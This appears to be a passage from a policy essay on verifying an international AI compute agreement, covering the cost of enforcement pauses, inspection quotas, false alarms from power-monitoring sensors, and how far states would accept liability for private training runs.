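### Pauses as harassment

At $2 per chip-hour, a pause would cost about $480,000 a day in State C, and $48 million a day in a country that had to switch off a million chips. A rival could ask for pauses to slow down a competitor or interrupt a product launch. Baker and colleagues propose requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The agreement could also set a time limit on pauses and make the accuser pay for an unjustified one, just as the owners of a wrongly detained ship can claim compensation.

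MIRI's draft agreement limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each member's territory. This protects states from constant visits, but a state with something to hide might try to use up the quota by creating suspicious activity at compliant sites.

Honest mistakes could be as disruptive as harassment. In the earlier example, an excellent monitoring system produced about 36 false alarms a year. If each led to a five-day pause, an honest data centre would be off for about half the year. Requiring a second, independent check to confirm an alarm before any pause would reduce this to about one mistaken pause every 27 years.

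### Would states accept this?

Governments accepted responsibility for private space activity in 1967, when there was very little of it. But private companies already own much of the world's AI computing, and American companies rent chips to customers in many countries, so the United States would be taking on a large and immediate liability. It has been unwilling to accept even a general duty to stop harmful cyber operations from its territory, so it would probably resist a clause that made it responsible even when it was not at fault.

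Governments may more readily accept duties to report, admit inspectors and stop a run on request, because they can fulfil these by their own efforts but cannot guarantee that no company will ever deceive them. As with Luo's proposal, though, a state that secretly ordered a run could escape blame for it by meeting all these duties.

### Can a procedure make up for poor detectors?

A commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* doubts that a better procedure can solve the problem, arguing that the detector's false-alarm rate limits what any escalation procedure could attribute, no matter who runs it.

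This is right if each step only re-examines the original signal. A commission won't learn anything new about the chips by discussing the same power readings for six months. But an investigation can also gather evidence from interviews, invoices and logs, whose errors have different causes. As the earlier calculation showed, independent evidence can make an alarm far more convincing. An interview with an engineer might even reveal who gave the order, which better power sensors could not do.

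The false-alarm rate matters more under strict liability, though. When an accuser has to trace a run to a government, investigators look for a customer, a payment and a finished model, and finding none of them is a good sign that the alarm was false. If State C must answer for anything that happens on its territory, the members could penalize it without looking for any of these. They should therefore test the sensors thoroughly before adopting such a rule, and require independent confirmation of every alarm that could lead to a penalty.
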